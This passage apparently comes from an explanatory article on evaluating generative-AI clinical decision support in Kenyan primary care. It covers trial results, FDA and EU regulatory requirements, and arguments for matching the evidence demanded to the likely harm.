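In calls about a week after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they weren't feeling better, against 4.3% of the others. This difference could be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered. Whether patients sought care elsewhere was also a doubtful measure of quality. Those who had received medicines the physicians considered unsuitable were less likely to do so (7.9% against 12.3%), probably because they had got the drugs they expected.

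Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial from April to July 2025, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without the tool. Staff who didn't know the assignments phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as a return visit with the same symptoms, an unplanned referral to emergency care or a missed diagnosis.

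Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinicians and between clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The estimated effect was between 13 fewer failures and 1 more per 1,000 patients.

| Study | Experts who read the notes | Measures closer to the patient |
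|---|---|---|
| Abaluck and colleagues, 660 visits | Preferred plans revised with AI | Little or no improvement according to physicians on site, and no significant rise in detection by laboratory tests |
| Korom and colleagues, about 40,000 visits | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | 3.8% not feeling better, against 4.3% (within chance) |
| Agweyu and colleagues, 9,347 patients | 1.74 times the odds of a better rating for the diagnosis | Treatment failure in 2.2%, against 2.0% (within chance) |

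In all three studies, people who read the notes saw more benefit than researchers could establish in the patients. The tool comments on what clinicians write, so it may improve their notes more than their care. In the rollout, clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes. But the benefit to patients may also be real and too small or slow to detect. The Nairobi trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. Detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths and hospital stays would have required more than 100,000 patients.

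Six family physicians in the trial rated 2,000 of the notes and also decided which events counted as treatment failures. Two of them judged each event, and a third broke any tie. These decisions were still expert opinion, but they were about something that had happened to a patient, and the physicians didn't know which group the patient was in. The headline of the University of Birmingham's press release, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, is based on the favourable ratings. The press release also raises the question of whether the findings would carry over to richer countries, where care is already better.

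### What regulators accept

Regulators have often accepted much less than this. In *How Medical AI Devices Are Evaluated* (2021), Eric Wu and colleagues looked at 130 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved between 2015 and 2020. For 126 of them, the makers had submitted only retrospective studies. Most devices reach the American market after the maker shows that the new device is about as safe and effective as one already on sale, which seldom requires a trial.

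Newer rules cover more of what happens after release. Bellibatlu and colleagues describe the FDA's move towards change-control plans, in which a maker sets out in advance how it will modify a system that keeps changing. The EU's AI Act treats AI that informs clinical decisions as high-risk. Once the rules for such systems apply, makers will have to pass a conformity assessment, provide for human oversight, monitor the system in use and report serious incidents. Bellibatlu and colleagues complain that the reporting standards for AI trials list what a study must disclose but set no score that a system should reach before a trial starts.

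AI Consult didn't need clearance as a medical device because Kenya's regulator decided that the tool was outside its remit. The researchers went ahead with approval from an ethics committee and the county authorities.

### The case against asking for more

Delay can cost lives. During Penda's rollout, a young adult with chest pain and a fast pulse saw a clinician in the silent group and later died. The tool had raised several red alerts that the clinician couldn't see, and the reviewers thought the death might have been preventable. (A quicker release might not have been enough. An infant in the other group also died after red alerts, which the clinician may not have seen because the display was still unreliable.)

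The trial allows a rough estimate of how waiting would affect patients. Its central estimate is 5 fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients with the tool. If Penda's 400,000 yearly visits all resembled those in the trial, a year without the tool would mean 2,000 more failures. The ends of the interval give a range from 5,200 more failures to 400 fewer. The model costs about four US cents per patient, and the trial found no serious harm from it, so a clinic could reasonably keep using the tool while researchers collect more evidence.

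Trial results also go out of date quickly. PATH (2025), the health organisation that sponsored the Nairobi trial, announced it in March 2025, and the journal accepted the results in June 2026. The trial tested one version of GPT-4o. By July 2025, Korom and colleagues were using two newer models to grade the clinicians' notes. The pace of change is a serious objection to a full trial for every update, but some lessons from the trials don't depend on the model, such as the need to check that clinicians see the alerts. A developer can also compare a new version with the one used in the trial on the same stored cases, and run new trials only for large changes.

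Some harms, such as those from an unattended gas leak, can't ethically be tested by letting them happen. Invented inputs are the best available evidence for these. A landlord's staff could send 300 realistic gas leak reports through the live program, with a plumber standing by in case a real report arrives at the same time. Even if the program catches all 300, real tenants may describe a leak in ways the staff didn't think of.

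These arguments are much weaker against random review, which causes no delay and applies to whichever version is running. They are strongest against long trials of systems whose mistakes do little harm. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* suggests matching the evidence to the likely harm, the number of patients affected, how closely clinicians supervise the system, and how quickly a change can be reversed. A blinded comparison on stored cases, followed by a monitored release, may be enough for a narrow, low-risk change. Broad changes that could do serious harm and are hard to undo need a prospective study in the place where people will use the system.

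Suppose the landlord's program only sorts messages by urgency, and a manager still reads all of them within the hour. A mistake then delays a tenant's message by a few minutes, and a score of 97% on last year's messages is enough to start with. If nobody reads the messages marked "can wait" until the following week, the same score is not nearly enough, because one of them may report a gas leak.
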